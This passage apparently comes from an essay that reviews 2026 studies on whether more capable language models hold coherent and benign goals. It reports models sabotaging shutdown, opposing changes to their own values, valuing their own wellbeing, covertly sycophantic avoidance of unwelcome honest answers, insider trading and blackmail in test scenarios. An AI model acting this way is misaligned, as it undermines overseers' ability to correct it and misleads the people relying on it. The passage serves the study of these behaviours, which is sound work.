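These were stated preferences and had no consequences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that what language models say they prefer often differs from what they choose in more realistic situations. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, addressed part of this problem by making 20 models start on the tasks they chose. A model might choose, for example, between sorting a short list alphabetically and sorting one twice as long. Here too, cycles were rarer and preferences stronger in more capable models. This is better evidence about dispositions, but choosing between two lists is very different from pursuing a goal for years.

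A model may also be indifferent between two options even if it consistently picks one when forced to choose. In one of Mazeika's tests, models had to choose between saving the lives of people from different countries. Graham and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues later added a neutral option to this kind of question, and GPT-4o took it every time. A model with no preference might still choose consistently if it always relied on the same weak association with a country's name. Graham and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Ajayi and colleagues made small changes to the options. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, but models at every level of capability often didn't.

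Some of the trend could also come from what developers train for. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. If the most capable models also get the most of this training, their consistency isn't due only to their intelligence.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, started from the opposite idea, that more intelligent things tend to behave *less* coherently. They gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

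$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. On their interpretation, an AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal would show mostly bias, and one that was a "hot mess" would show mostly variance.

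Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

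Their measure can rise even while a model is becoming more consistent, as these invented figures show:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Larger | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 75% |

The larger model's answers vary less than the smaller model's, but its error-incoherence is three times as high because it makes far fewer systematic mistakes. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is relative. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the same data and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend.

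"Goal" also means something different in this study. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a correct result to measure bias, so the goal is the one the testers intended. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer about chemistry isn't pursuing that answer the way a maximiser pursues paperclips. They also assume that training rewarded the right thing in these tasks. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve, which is much closer to the case Bostrom fears.

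The results of Mazeika and Hägele can both be true, because a more capable model could rank outcomes more consistently and still make unpredictable mistakes on its hardest problems.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine leading models into three simulated jobs to test what they do when their instructions conflict with other considerations. In one job, the model monitors an industrial plant and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. They wrote the situation in five ways, each with five levels of severity, and ran each combination 100 times. They also added versions in which everyone concerned agreed on what to do, for a total of 10,500 trials per model.

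Rewording the situation without changing its severity changed how often a model took the action in question by as much as 99 percentage points. None of the nine models behaved coherently across all three jobs, and success in one job didn't predict success in another.

Graham's point about indifference may explain some of this, since either choice was defensible in the main versions and the wording might have determined which one a model made. But we wouldn't rely on a plant manager whose response to a leak depended on how someone phrased the report. Leading models seem to be consistent when a question has a clear answer and much less so when their instructions conflict with something else. An AI trying to take over the world would constantly face such conflicts. This is evidence about how present systems typically behave, and it doesn't limit what developers could build.

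### Do more capable models have better goals?

A consistent agent can be kind or terrible, so we also need to know what capable models prefer. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more similar as their capability increased. They suspect this happened because the models learned from largely the same text, though someone who thinks that intelligence leads to moral truth might also expect the result.

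Some of the preferences they found are also hard to describe as moral truth. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Khan and colleagues' test with a neutral option gives good reason to doubt that GPT-4o really had the first preference, but weaker reason to think that its preferences were good.

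The trend on power was better, since more capable models tended to show a weaker preference for outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion. Models' preference for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't change with capability.

Larger models were also more opposed to changes in their own values. Mazeika and colleagues measured this by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asking the model how it ranked those futures. If the argument for goal preservation is right, a capable agent would dislike such a reversal. But the models only ranked descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show present models actively resisting attempts to change them. Whether the tendency is good also depends on the values, since we would want a kind AI to refuse Sekatskaya's Psychopathy Pill.

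Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by training it to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training examples. The result modestly supports the buildability claim, because the same model could have different values. It doesn't show that developers could have given the model any values they chose without harming its abilities.

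Wang and colleagues also found mixed preferences when they offered models a choice of tasks. The models preferred questions where they could be very helpful, and avoided obscene or potentially harmful ones. But all 20 models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimate that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 percent of the time. They call this avoidance "covert sycophancy", because a model that can avoid the subject doesn't need to flatter anyone.

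More capable models were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task. This isn't a terrible goal, but it is odd, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. Wang and colleagues think many of the preferences they found are hard to explain by what training rewarded. If they are right, dispositions can differ from the reward function in these models as well as in simple programs that collect keys.

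Newer models haven't become steadily less susceptible to emergent misalignment either. GPT-4.1 was more susceptible than the older GPT-4o, but the two newest of the eight models in the study by Domingues and colleagues were the least susceptible.

Bad behaviour in a test isn't always evidence of a bad goal. In an experiment that Graham and colleagues discuss, Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, which looks like the drive for survival that Bostrom and Omohundro predicted. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the resistance mostly disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, so the models may have been trying to follow unclear instructions.

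Other misconduct is also sensitive to wording. Libert and colleagues report that paraphrasing a scenario could change how often a model engaged in illegal insider trading by up to 88.7 percentage points. In another experiment they cite, calling the model "the AI system" instead of giving it a name had a larger effect on its tendency to blackmail people than removing the explicit conflict over its goal. These results make it less likely that the models were acting on a fixed and terrible final goal. They offer little reassurance to anyone who depends on these models, because a change of wording could also make a well-behaved model behave badly.

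Companies train chatbots to be helpful and harmless, and they may put more effort into this with their best models. So even if more capable chatbots behave better on the whole, the cause might be this extra effort and not intelligence. To separate the two, researchers would have to train equally capable systems to pursue different goals and see which ones kept both their abilities and their goals. The fine-tuning experiments do this on a small scale, but they start with models that had already learned most of what they know from human writing, so they don't show whether a system could become equally capable if its only goal from the start were to make paperclips.
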